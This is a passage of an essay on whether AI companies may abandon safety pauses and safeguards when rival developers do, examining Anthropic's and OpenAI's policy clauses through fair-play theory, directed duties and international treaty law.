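# Restraint owed to rival AI companies and restraint owed to the public

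## What AI companies have promised, and to whom restraint is owed

Companies that build the most capable AI systems ("developers") have warned for some years that future systems could carry catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. Since 2023 a dozen of them have published policies on how they intend to manage that risk. Much of what they promise is restraint, which means delaying, limiting or stopping the training or release of an AI system to keep catastrophic risk down. A developer that exercises restraint loses revenue and, because developers compete, can also lose its place among the leaders. This raises the question of whether a developer may drop its safeguards if a rival, meaning another developer that competes to build systems of the same class, drops its own.

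On one view, restraint is part of an understanding among competitors and ends when competitors stop honouring it. On another, developers owe restraint to the public, who would bear a catastrophe and take no part in the developers' decisions. The public broke no understanding, so on this view a rival's carelessness doesn't reduce what a developer owes them. The companies themselves lean towards a third view, that a careful developer protects the public better by continuing than by stepping aside. Which view seems right depends a good deal on whom the developer owed restraint to in the first place, and the companies have seldom said. But they have written clauses about what happens when rivals misbehave, and the wording of those clauses is useful evidence.

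### Anthropic's pause commitment and its exceptions

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's comparison of the old and new versions on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic originally defined levels of capability and, for each level, the safeguards it would need against misuse and theft of a model. If a model was going to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models until safeguards had brought the risk down to an acceptable level.

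The pause always had an exception. In the 2023 version, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent unless someone stopped it, in a situation where AI could help stop it. A rival that was only ahead, or only somewhat less careful, would not have fitted that description.

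Version 2.0, of October 2024, had a much wider exception. As Williams and Freund report it, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another actor had passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The actor did not have to be malicious, and no catastrophe had to be near. Anthropic added that it would then invest heavily in arguing to the US government for regulation. The earlier exception covered something close to a wartime emergency, while this one covered an ordinary situation in a competitive industry, where someone else is ahead and less careful.

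Williams and Freund conclude that all of the old commitments were conditional in principle. They also observe that many people nonetheless took the pause as binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them, which makes it awkward for the company to point to those conditions later. The meaning of a promise depends partly on its text and partly on what the promisor knowingly let others expect, and for the pause commitment the two came to differ.

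On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the pause commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4, effective from 8 July and still current in November, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the risk depends on what all developers do and one that pauses alone may only leave the least careful to set the pace. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

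That remark can mean that it is unfair to expect Anthropic to keep to restraints its competitors have dropped, or that restraint by Anthropic alone would benefit nobody. The first is a claim about what competitors owe one another, and the second is a prediction about the consequences for everybody else. Much of the public argument shifts between the two without distinguishing them.

Anthropic's rewritten policy has two tiers. The first lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. This is mainly to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, including automated filters on dangerous requests, access controls, and security against model theft. The second lists far more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. For example, once AI can automate AI research, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that its models will not make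 even users backed by a leading state significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Williams and Freund describe the result as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if competitors fell short. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them if competitors do the same, or if it has a clear lead. But nobody knows exactly what safeguards a competitor has in place. That uncertainty presumably left the restraint in place under the older arrangement, whereas now it keeps the extra restraint from starting. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions hold.

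Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to accept it, with reservations. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the commitment and actually paused, falling behind as a result. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception when the time came, which would have given it a reason to argue that it added little to the risk even when that wasn't true. Or it could drop the commitment and say so. They prefer the third option because it is honest, and admit they never thought a real pause was likely. But they think the old commitment was still useful, since breaking it in public would have been embarrassing and keeping it would have been a credible alarm. They also argue that if the problem is collective action, as Anthropic reasons, the company should be pushing harder for strong regulation than it has.

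Anthropic has since moved some way in that direction. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thinks halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and he wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety. In October, Anthropic (2026) set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 to publish options for governing the pace of AI development or explain why it had decided not to.

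### Three scenarios, and the one they leave out

Anthropic's current promises about competitors are in an appendix to the policy, which sets out three scenarios. Two of them depend on the term "highly capable", which refers to models past a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also considers the threshold crossed if AI progress is running, or Anthropic expects it to run, at double the pace it would have without significant help from AI, and automated research is a plausible cause.

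In the first scenario, Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and release as needed to get one, for as long as it believes its lead is significant.

In the second case, competitors have strong safety measures. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or is developing a highly capable model can make that same strong argument, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can do so.

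The third is what Anthropic calls general upleveling. If a single competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay anything.

These looked hypothetical in February, but less so since 10 November 2026, when Anthropic declared the research threshold met in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with the other documents of that month. The declaration rests on what Anthropic expects of future models and on its overall rate of progress. In the system card for its newest model, dated a day earlier, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not crossed the threshold. The two documents do not fully match the appendix, which concerns a model that exists or is imminent.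 The declaration concerns a pace of progress, and Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind or when it expects them.

In August Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had seen the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. It thought it plausible that the threshold had been crossed by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. When a measurement is this close to the threshold in a promise, and the company that made the promise judges whether the threshold has been crossed, outsiders can't do much to enforce the promise.

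The scenarios do not cover the case in the practical question, where a careless rival is level with Anthropic or close behind. The first does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second does not apply because not every competitor has strong measures. The third involves no duty to delay.

That case is covered only by the list of unconditional protections, some disclosure rules, and a freedom to pause. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even where the scenarios do not apply, and it added in a note on the April 2026 revision that it may pause whenever it thinks fit (Anthropic, 2026). Amodei goes further, writing in a parenthesis that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The company has used this freedom, at least for releases, as Eadicicco (2026) reported at the end of November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced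 AI models to improve safety*. But because Anthropic is free to pause rather than obliged to, nobody outside the company can hold it to pausing.

The disclosure rules are more binding. Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. If it judges the risk from the industry as a whole to be high, and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own contribution is relatively small, it must describe how its safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to bring about regulation. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that helps govern the company.

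### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, addresses the same case directly in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. The company tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, each with a High and a Critical level. Before release, a model at the High level needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the Critical level, safeguards must be in place during development, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has worked out what they should be.

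OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework has a short section on marginal risk, the danger that one developer adds to what others have already created. If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on four conditions. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this. It must judge that lowering its own safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must acknowledge the change publicly. And it must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information that supports this claim. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists all four in one sentence as things the company would do before or while adjusting its safeguards.

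Two of these conditions are weaker than they look. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival sets no minimum standard. If the rival's safeguards are very poor, they are easy to beat, and if they get worse, OpenAI's may too. The main limit therefore has to come from the condition on overall risk, which depends on how "meaningfully" is interpreted. Suppose five developers each relax their safeguards, judging that this adds a fifth of a percentage point to the chance of a disaster and that the increase is too small to matter. Together they would add a full point while each kept to its policy, and nothing in the clause rules this out.

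Even when OpenAI has not invoked the exception, its safety advisers consider the baseline risk from other companies' releases, among other factors, when deciding whether safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI still uses the framework, and in a post of 28 May, OpenAI (2026) described it as the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks. The post introduced a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. Under this second framework, if the risk remaining after mitigation is above acceptable levels, OpenAI does not release the model until further measures have brought it down. The rule makes no exception for what rivals do.

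### Duties to someone

If Ana promises Ben that she will feed his cat while he is away, she owes it to Ben to do so. If she forgets, she wrongs Ben, even though it is the cat that goes hungry. Ben can also release her from the promise, for example by telling her that his sister will feed the cat. Philosophers call this a directed duty, which is a duty to someone in particular, whom you wrong by breaking it and who can sometimes release you from it. As the example shows, the person to whom you owe something need not be the one who benefits.

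Suppose two factories share a river upstream of a town, and their owners agree that each will clean its waste water. Each spends money relying on the other's promise, and each would have a grievance if the other quietly stopped and undercut it on price. They owe each other a reciprocity-based duty, one that rests on others doing their part in a shared arrangement. If the second owner stops, she can hardly complain when the first one stops too.

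But even before the agreement, the first owner also had a duty not to poison the people who drink the water. He owes this harm-based duty to the townspeople, who never signed the agreement and so haven't broken it.

The two duties require the same behaviour, so they are usually impossible to tell apart. They differ in who could release the factory owner from them. The other owner could release him from their agreement, but it would plainly still be wrong for him to pour untreated waste into the river. He therefore owes the restraint to somebody else as well.

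The test concerns consent, but it still applies when a rival defects, meaning it fails to exercise the restraint that was agreed or expected, even though defecting is not consenting. People can give up their own claims by waiving them or by behaving so badly that they lose the right to complain, but they can't give up someone else's claims in either way. If a rival's signed consent could not have permitted a developer to endanger the public, it is hard to see how the rival's misbehavior could.

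A serious reply is that when the second factory stops cleaning its waste, the facts change along with the relationship between the owners. The river may now be so foul that cleaning the first factory's waste saves nobody, and that may well change what the first owner has to do. But the same would follow if a natural seam of arsenic had opened upstream and nobody had breached any obligation. The reply therefore rests on the state of the river, not on the other owner's bad faith. For AI, the equivalent question is what a developer's restraint would still achieve for the people at risk, which has to be answered with evidence and can't be inferred from a rival's conduct.

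The public has no clear way to release a developer from a duty of restraint. A person can accept a risk to himself but not on his neighbour's behalf, and small children cannot accept one at all. When a danger reaches everyone alive, there is no procedure for collecting everyone's consent. A government licence settles what is legal in that country, but it is much more doubtful that the licence also waives the moral claims of its citizens, let alone those of people in other countries.

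Companies can also take on obligations by promising the public directly. Unlike a harm-based duty, a promise has conditions set by the company that makes it, which matters for all the exceptions above. If Anthropic promised in 2024 to hold back unless a rival went ahead without equivalent safeguards, then going ahead in that event breaks no promise. But an exception in a promise limits only the promise. If a developer has a duty not to endanger people that doesn't depend on any promise, it can't exempt itself from that duty in a footnote.

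### Reading the clauses

Neither company uses this vocabulary. Sorting their clauses by whom they protect is an interpretation based on the philosophical distinction, not on anything the companies have said about their obligations.

Anthropic's 2023 emergency exception is the easy case. The reckless actor is not a party to Anthropic's commitment and could not release the company from it. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only to stop a catastrophe, so the exception serves the same people as the rule.

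The 2024 exception resembles a bargain with Anthropic's rivals, but it was only a condition about their conduct. Suppose all of Anthropic's competitors had written to say that they would keep their own safeguards but had no objection if Anthropic dropped its own. The letter would have changed nothing, because the exception applied only if a competitor actually went without equivalent safeguards. That competitor did not need to have promised anything first. The most likely reason for the condition concerns the effects of restraint, which seemed pointless or too great a disadvantage once others were unrestrained.

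The scenario in which Anthropic leads is even less like a bargain. Rivals who have fallen behind would welcome the leader's delay. They would never ask to release Anthropic from it, since they would gain nothing by doing so. A leader would hold back only for the sake of people its model might harm. The promise ends when the lead shrinks, because delay then has greater downsides and may be less useful, and ending it requires nobody's consent.

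If either policy has a reciprocal clause, it is the one about competitors with strong safety measures. A company that has invested in good safeguards has a fair grievance, which it could waive, against one that skips them and takes its customers. Anthropic's explanation partly supports this reading, since the company hopes that commitments like these, together with visible proof that others take safety seriously, will prevent an inadvertent race to the bottom. But the clause is an odd bargain, because it applies only if *all* the competitors at that level have strong measures. If four rivals are careful and one is careless, Anthropic's commitment lapses towards all five, and the four lose their assurance through no fault of their own. Some pacts among many parties do work this way, but an agreement that one defector can dissolve for everyone gives careful companies little to rely on and the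 public even less.

In the upleveling scenario, a competitor's better safeguard shows that such a measure is possible without too great a burden, and Anthropic commits to trying to match it. The competitor cannot release Anthropic from that commitment, and Anthropic does not owe it thanks for the advantage it loses.

The conditions in OpenAI's clause concern the public, although the clause begins with a rival's misconduct and so sounds like a rule of fair dealing. The overall risk of severe harm is a risk to the public, and the public acknowledgement is addressed to the public. A rival's consent would not meet any of the four conditions. This is even clearer in the documents OpenAI wrote to satisfy the law, because no competitor can excuse a company from a statute.

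These texts give little support to a developer that claims it is free to abandon restraint because its rivals broke a deal. Nearly every clause treats rivals as circumstances that make restraint more or less burdensome, or more or less useful. The developer would have to show that competitors had an unwritten understanding and that restraint was owed only to them.

### Lapse, outweighing and a change in what the duty requires

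A developer may be permitted to do what its duty would normally forbid for different reasons, and the reason affects what it still owes afterwards. Ana's promise about the cat shows how. If Ben comes home early, her duty lapses because the condition it rested on no longer holds, so she need not go and has nothing to explain. If she stops on her way to help at a road accident, something more important outweighs her duty, but the duty still exists. She owes Ben a call and should go round later if there is still time. If the cat falls ill and must not eat, what her duty requires changes. She must still look after the cat, but that now means taking it to the vet.

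The quickest way to tell which of these a company has in mind is to look at what it still expects to do after dropping the original safeguard. By that measure, the 2023 emergency exception is a case of outweighing. The need to stop a disaster takes priority over restraint for as long as the emergency lasts, and nothing suggests that Anthropic's obligation would end afterwards.

The 2024 exception is harder to classify. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards, which looks like a lapse, but it also committed Anthropic to pressing the US government for regulation that would reduce the risk. Someone whose duty has ended does not take on a new task in its place, so the commitment makes more sense if Anthropic thought it still owed the public protection and meant to seek through regulation what it could not provide through its own safeguards.

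Since February 2026, most of the stronger restraint has applied only when its conditions hold, so before then there is no commitment to lapse. The exception is the leader's delay, which ends when the company loses its lead. The rules on risk reports work differently. Anthropic undertakes to disclose when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models make its own contribution look small, and to explain whether the benefits justify the risk. The benefits may outweigh the danger to the public, but the company still has to answer for that danger.

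OpenAI's clause is the clearest example of changed content. It changes the level of safeguards in one area of capability while keeping the aim of not adding meaningfully to the risk of severe harm.

These differences affect what a developer must do next. If its duty has lapsed, it need not return to its old safeguards when the rival starts behaving well again, unless there is a new agreement. If the duty was outweighed, it must depart from its safeguards as little as it can and return as soon as it can. If the content of the duty has changed, it has to keep asking what now protects people, and the answer can be stricter than before. In the river example, when the second factory starts dumping, the water may already be past saving, or the pollution may have risen to just under the level at which people begin to die. In the second case, the first factory's waste, which was harmless while the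 river was clean, would kill people, so its owner has to clean it more thoroughly than he ever agreed to.

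## The case that restraint ends when rivals abandon it

A developer that drops a safeguard because a rival dropped one first can appeal to an ordinary idea about fairness. When several people each give something up so that all of them do better, none may take the benefit and skip the sacrifice, and if some do, the others need not keep sacrificing for their sake. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated this as a principle in 1955, and John Rawls developed it more fully in 1964 under the name of fair play. They were writing about citizens and the law, and neither applied the principle to AI developers, but Finley (2021), in *The Principle of Fairness and Natural Duties*, argues that it binds corporations as well as people.

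### The principle of fair play

Hart's version, which Simmons quotes and discusses in *Justification and Legitimacy*, concerns people who run a joint enterprise under rules that limit what each may do. Those who have kept to the rules when required have a right that the people who benefited should keep to them too. Hart says the obligation is "due to the cooperating members of the society", so it is a directed duty to the people who did their part. Klosko (2020), in *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice*, gives the example of Alice, whose neighbours organise a supper to which everyone is to bring a dish. Alice wrongs the neighbours who cooked by coming empty-handed and eating their food.

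Rawls added that the scheme must be just and benefit everyone in it. Cooperating must require some sacrifice from each participant. The benefits must depend on all or nearly all of them cooperating, but someone who doesn't cooperate must still be able to enjoy them, since otherwise nobody could cheat. The person must also have accepted the benefits, not merely received them. Simmons illustrates the difference with a mad doctor who kidnaps someone and injects him with a drug that turns out to make him stronger and cleverer. The victim has benefited without accepting anything. Klosko thinks acceptance is unnecessary for some goods, such as national defence, which nobody can decline. In his view, receiving such a good is enough if it is indispensable and worth the burden of providing it, and if that burden is divided fairly.

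This disagreement matters mostly when developers have no pact with one another. A company that signs a pact to delay has accepted its rivals' restraint, but one whose rivals happen to be careful may only have received it. Simmons also expects members of a cooperative scheme to make deliberate sacrifices for a shared goal and to have good grounds for relying on one another, and public statements do little to meet those conditions. Over nine hours on a Saturday in September 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). But their proposals depended on the companies acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation (Huamani and Chan, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Endorsing a slowdown is not yet a sacrifice, and it doesn't by itself give a company a claim to restraint from its rivals.

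If there was never a scheme of mutual restraint, a developer owed its rivals no restraint, and the argument is quickly settled. The argument is more interesting when a scheme did exist and someone broke it.

### What defection removes

A developer that went ahead when it should have waited loses its right to demand that the others wait, because Hart gave that right to those who had submitted to the restrictions when required.

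Defection also ends a benefit. Rivals' restraint mainly gives a developer time to run its tests without losing customers, researchers and investors to a company that skipped them. A rival's release cuts that time short, but it doesn't cancel what the developer owes for benefits it has already received. If Alice has eaten her neighbour's pie at a shared meal, she still owes the neighbour something even if somebody else brought nothing. In the same way, a developer that has benefited from one rival's restraint for six months still owes that rival something after a different company defects, though the obligation stops growing.

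The case also depends on whether enough others still comply. One driver who breaks the emissions rules in a city of a million drivers makes no difference to the air. With only four or five companies at the frontier, all of them have to comply, because a single release can end the advantage each of them gets from waiting.

Simmons thinks Rawls should never have included the condition that a scheme's benefits depend on nearly everyone cooperating. He imagines a community that bans evening lawn-watering to keep up the water pressure, although the pressure would hold if half the members watered. Simmons argues that a member who waters his lawn anyway still treats the others unfairly, because he is taking advantage of their good faith. By the same reasoning, one developer's defection wouldn't free a second to take advantage of a third that is still waiting. But in Simmons's example the community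 keeps its water pressure. If the defector is at the frontier and its release has made everyone else's waiting pointless, the scheme no longer produces a benefit, and the argument that the obligation has lapsed looks good. If the defector is far behind, most of the benefit remains and Simmons is right.

Defection also makes the burdens unfair, because those who still comply bear them while the defector shares the benefit. According to *The Principle of Fairness, Legal Obligation and the Value of Choice*, Rawls required a scheme to be just, and in an earlier article he had also wanted its members to recognise it as fair. Simmons doubts that unfairness to some members releases the rest. He suggests that people owe a scheme in proportion to what it allows them to gain. On that view, a partial defection reduces the duty without ending it.

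The duty of restraint toward rivals most clearly ends when all of them have gone ahead. Finley starts from the philosopher Richard Arneson's version of the principle of fair play, in which cooperators have a right to cooperation in return, at least when someone's failure to comply would burden them. The last developer still waiting has no cooperators left to burden. Its duty of fair play has lapsed in the strict sense, so it has nothing to make up for later.

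### Conditional promises and the complaint of exploitation

An explicit agreement gives a developer a simpler reason to end its restraint when rivals abandon theirs. Lewinsohn argues in *Paid on Both Sides* that in an ordinary exchange, each party agrees to do its part in order to get the other to do the same, and each makes its willingness conditional on the other's.

Whether a rival's release frees a developer from its promise to delay depends a good deal on the wording. If the developer promised to delay for as long as its rival does, the promise ends when the rival releases a model. If two developers instead exchange unconditional promises to delay for six months and one breaks its word, the other's promise, as worded, still holds. The other developer is freed by a further principle, that nobody may insist on a bargain they have broken themselves, and this principle works only against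 the one who broke the bargain. The conditional promise therefore protects a company better. Its drawback is that if two companies each promise to delay for as long as the other does, and neither ever starts delaying, both have kept their word.

A company can complain of being exploited even if its rivals never promised restraint. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a company that pauses while the rest continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, with the world no safer for it. The paper also cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, much of it in commitments that stretch years ahead. Such commitments make a delay more painful, since a company that holds back presumably has to keep paying for the chips. When a rival defects, part of what the company loses becomes the rival's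 gain. Finley describes four friends who keep a trench clear so that all of them have running water. If one stops digging, the other three have to do his share while he goes on drinking. A developer that waits while a rival sells is in much the same position as the three, except that the rival also takes its customers.

This is a real grievance against the rival, and probably the one that executives feel most keenly. Had the developer lost the same ground because a fire destroyed its data centre, few people would think that the fire entitled it to skip its safety tests. The added wrong of being exploited is a matter between the two companies, and the natural remedy is for the exploiter to pay compensation or lose business. The size of the loss is a separate consideration, and it can certainly limit a duty to help. Klosko, for example, doubts that anyone must enter a burning building that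 might collapse at any minute, even to save a life. It is much less clear that a heavy loss also permits someone to put other people in danger.

### Three developers and one breach

Imagine three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, that agree not to release their next models until each has passed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. The tests should take six months. After two months Cedar releases its model untested. Alder wants to know what it may now do.

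*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) examines a proposed pact in which developers submit their models to a shared outside auditor, and each promises to pause certain work if any participant's model fails the tests. One company's failure would therefore lead to more restraint at the others. Failing a test is different from breaking a promise, but companies that can agree to this pact could also agree to stay bound when one of them breaks its promise. The pact may violate American antitrust law, which forbids competitors from restricting output together. Developers would not face that problem if the law required them to pause.

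Alder's agreement has no such clause, so Alder has to work out for itself whether it is released. The fullest rules on this come from international law. These rules bind states, not companies, but governments and courts have had to answer the same questions about whom a breach releases, how far and for how long.

Under the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a serious breach of a treaty with several parties lets the remaining parties suspend or end it by unanimous agreement, either with the defaulter alone or among all of them. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty on its own, but only between itself and the defaulter. It may suspend the whole treaty for itself only if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". Arms-control treaties are the obvious example. By the same rules, Alder and Birch could agree to go ahead together. If Birch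 wants to keep waiting, Alder needs to show that Cedar's release has radically changed every company's position. That is plausible if Cedar has the best model in the world and is signing up Alder's customers by the day, but not if Cedar is a distant third.

Alder can't get round this by ending its delay towards Cedar only. A country can raise a tariff against one other country, but a model release affects all of a company's competitors. Alder could stop sharing research with Cedar, or sue it, but releasing its model early would also break its word to Birch, which has done nothing wrong. The UN International Law Commission dealt with a similar situation between states in its commentary on *Countermeasures*, meaning otherwise unlawful steps that an injured state takes to make a wrongdoer comply. If such a step also breaks an obligation to a third state, it still wrongs that state.

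How much Alder may do depends on what Cedar did. The United Nations' article *Proportionality* requires countermeasures to be "commensurate with the injury suffered". If Cedar skipped only the cybersecurity tests and Alder lost some corporate customers as a result, Alder might be justified in offering those customers a limited version of its model early. It would struggle to justify ending all testing. Alder also has to be right about the facts. Before acting, a state must call on the other state to comply and offer to negotiate, and if it acts on a mistaken belief about the other's wrongdoing, it is responsible for its own breach. A developer that merely suspects a rival of cutting corners must still show restraint.

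Countermeasures must end once they have achieved their purpose and be reversible as far as possible. So if Cedar withdraws its model and submits it for testing, Alder should go back to waiting. The need for reversibility also affects how Alder may release its model in the meantime. Alder can take down a model that runs on its own servers, but if it publishes the weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy, it can't get them back.

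After one breach, Alder and Birch could reasonably insist on stricter inspection before they return, and stay out if Cedar refuses it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which is about pacts between countries, points out that computing power keeps growing during a pause that everyone honours, so a party that later cheats in secret could catch up with the frozen frontier sooner than it could have at the start. An agreement holds only while the other parties still have time to respond to cheating.

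A developer can therefore claim to be permanently free of the whole duty, towards everyone, only if a breach left the agreement pointless. For a less serious breach, the argument supports a partial and temporary suspension, preferably one that the other faithful parties have agreed to.

### Whose claims defection cancels

The tests were meant to check whether a model could, for example, help somebody make a biological weapon, and the people who would die in such an attack were never parties to the agreement. Like the townspeople downstream of the two factories, they keep their claims whatever Cedar does or Birch agrees to.

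International law makes the same distinction. In 2008 a tribunal heard a claim by an American company, Corn Products International, over a tax that Mexico defended as a countermeasure against the United States. The tribunal held that NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, gave investors rights separate from their government's, and that Mexico could not take these away through a measure against the United States. The United Nations' *Countermeasures in respect of an internationally wrongful act* reports this ruling and one from a year earlier, in which another tribunal accepted that the defence could in principle succeed against investors. The law is clearer on people's basic protection. Under the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), no breach by another state permits a countermeasure that affects fundamental human rights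 obligations. The International Law Commission's reason is that states owe these obligations to individuals as well as to one another. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that ends a treaty keeps any duty it would have had without it.

The Commission's commentary also covers bystanders who have no complaint. If a state suspends a trade agreement and some companies go bankrupt, those companies can't object unless they had individual rights in the matter. A defender of lapse should say that the public is in the same position. The developers' mutual restraint made everyone else safer, but that safety was only a product of the scheme, and the public had no right to keep it when the scheme collapsed.

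This case is the best reply available, and it draws heavily on Klosko's work. His opponents, Simmons among them, argue that where a good is as vital as national defence, fairness among contributors has little to do with the obligation to help provide it. If such an obligation exists, they say, it comes from a natural duty, which people owe to others in general without having done anything to take it on. Klosko answers by comparing Anne, who lives under a community's protection, with Ben, who lives outside it. Both refuse to contribute to the community's defence, but it has a much stronger complaint against Anne, although a general duty to supply vital goods would bind both alike. Carl, whom another country defends, owes his contribution to that country. Klosko also asks whom a general duty to benefit others is meant to serve, and how it could require heavy sacrifices when duties to help normally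 stop well short of them. He concludes that people owe their contributions to those who supply the good alongside them. If safety from AI is a good that developers supply jointly, it seems to follow that each developer owes its restraint to the others, and that once they stop there is nobody left to repay.

Klosko's example of clean air strengthens the reply. Adam lives in a large community whose members keep the air clean by fitting catalytic converters and driving less. If he did neither, nobody could detect the difference, so Klosko writes that "he is not hurting anyone". Adam's only wrong would be free riding, and that wrong would disappear if his neighbours gave up their efforts. A developer whose situation was really like Adam's would be free to go ahead once its rivals had.

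The reply can put developers in Adam's situation only if one company's release makes no noticeable difference to the danger. That is hard to believe when only a handful of companies are at the frontier and a single model could do great harm by itself. A developer might still argue that its rivals have already created the danger and that it adds nothing to it. But this argument, like the point about the river that is already foul, is about effects and doesn't depend on the rivals' breach.

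The reply also works only if restraint is a way of benefiting people rather than of avoiding harm to them. Klosko's argument concerns duties to provide benefits. He reports that Rawls counted the duty not to harm others among the natural duties, which everyone owes to everyone. Discussing a theory derived from Kant, he remarks that a negative duty, a duty to avoid doing wrong, would probably cope better with the problem of costs. His other difficulty, about which people the duty serves, hardly arises, since a duty not to harm is owed to whoever the act would harm. Suppose two farmers maintain a flood bank that happens to keep a village dry. If one gives up and the other can't hold back the river alone, she may perhaps stop as well. The case is different if the water stands behind dams that the farmers built for their own use, and an untested AI model is more like that water. Keeping her own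 dam in repair isn't doing the other farmer's share, so she can leave aside the dispute over whether people must do more when others do less.

Finley gives an example that supports the same conclusion. A city pollutes its own air and that of the city next door, then starts a scheme to clean up. The neighbours benefit but owe nothing towards the cost, because the city is only righting a wrong it did to them. Although the scheme produces the cleaner air, the neighbours had a claim to it before the scheme began.

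A defender could still insist that nobody has any claims before people make agreements. Thomas Hobbes held something like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he grounded all moral and political principles in a social contract, whereas Hume and Rawls grounded only the principles of justice that way. Hobbes's view has a consequence that is hard to accept when applied to a pact among companies. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar had all privately agreed to skip the tests and release their models together. None would have broken an agreement with the others, and if the public's protection came only from their agreement, they would have wronged nobody.

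## The case that the duty not to endanger the public remains

On Hobbes's view, the public would have only the protection that companies happened to promise one another. The opposite view is that people have some claims on each other before they make any agreement, including a claim not to be put in serious danger. There is a five-step argument from this claim to a duty that remains even after rivals stop restraining themselves.

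1. Everyone whom a developer's AI system could kill has a claim on that developer not to put them in serious danger without adequate justification.
2. These people made no agreement with the developers, so they have broken none.
3. Only the person who holds such a claim can waive it, or forfeit it through his or her own conduct.
4. When a rival drops its safeguards, the people at risk have neither waived their claim nor done anything to forfeit it.
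5. Their claim therefore still stands after the rival's defection.

A claim can stand and still be outweighed, as Ben's claim on Ana was when she stopped at the road accident. So a developer might be justified in continuing if, for example, doing so actually made the public safer, but not merely because a rival went first.

The word "serious" matters too, because people impose small risks on one another all the time. A pilot who flies over a town adds a tiny chance of death for everyone below, and hardly anyone thinks he wrongs them. AI developers can't easily claim that their own risks are this small. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of getting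 AI systems to behave as people intend. A year earlier, according to The Washington Times (2026), Amodei had put the chance of catastrophic consequences at 25 percent, though he was counting severe job disruption as well as loss of human control. Both figures are personal guesses about AI as a whole, not estimates of what a single company adds. Still, someone who believes figures like these can't treat his own company's share of the risk as comparable to the risk from a plane passing overhead.

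### Claims that wrongdoers keep

People sometimes forfeit claims by behaving badly. A man who attacks a stranger with a knife can't complain when she hits him. An innocent bystander must surely keep any claim that a wrongdoer keeps, so it is worth asking how much a wrongdoer can lose.

Half of *Moral Dimensions* (2008), by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, is about blame, as Gibbard explains in his review, *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*. Scanlon's account of blame does not overtly rely on contractualism, his general theory of right and wrong, so a reader can accept the account without the theory. Scanlon thinks blaming someone means changing one's relationship with them in response to what their conduct reveals about their attitudes. We may stop trusting wrongdoers, refuse to make agreements with them, decline to help with their projects and take no pleasure in their successes. But Scanlon holds that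 even people who don't care whether they can justify their conduct to others keep some basic claims on us. We still may not injure or kill them, and we must help them in dire need and keep our promises to them.

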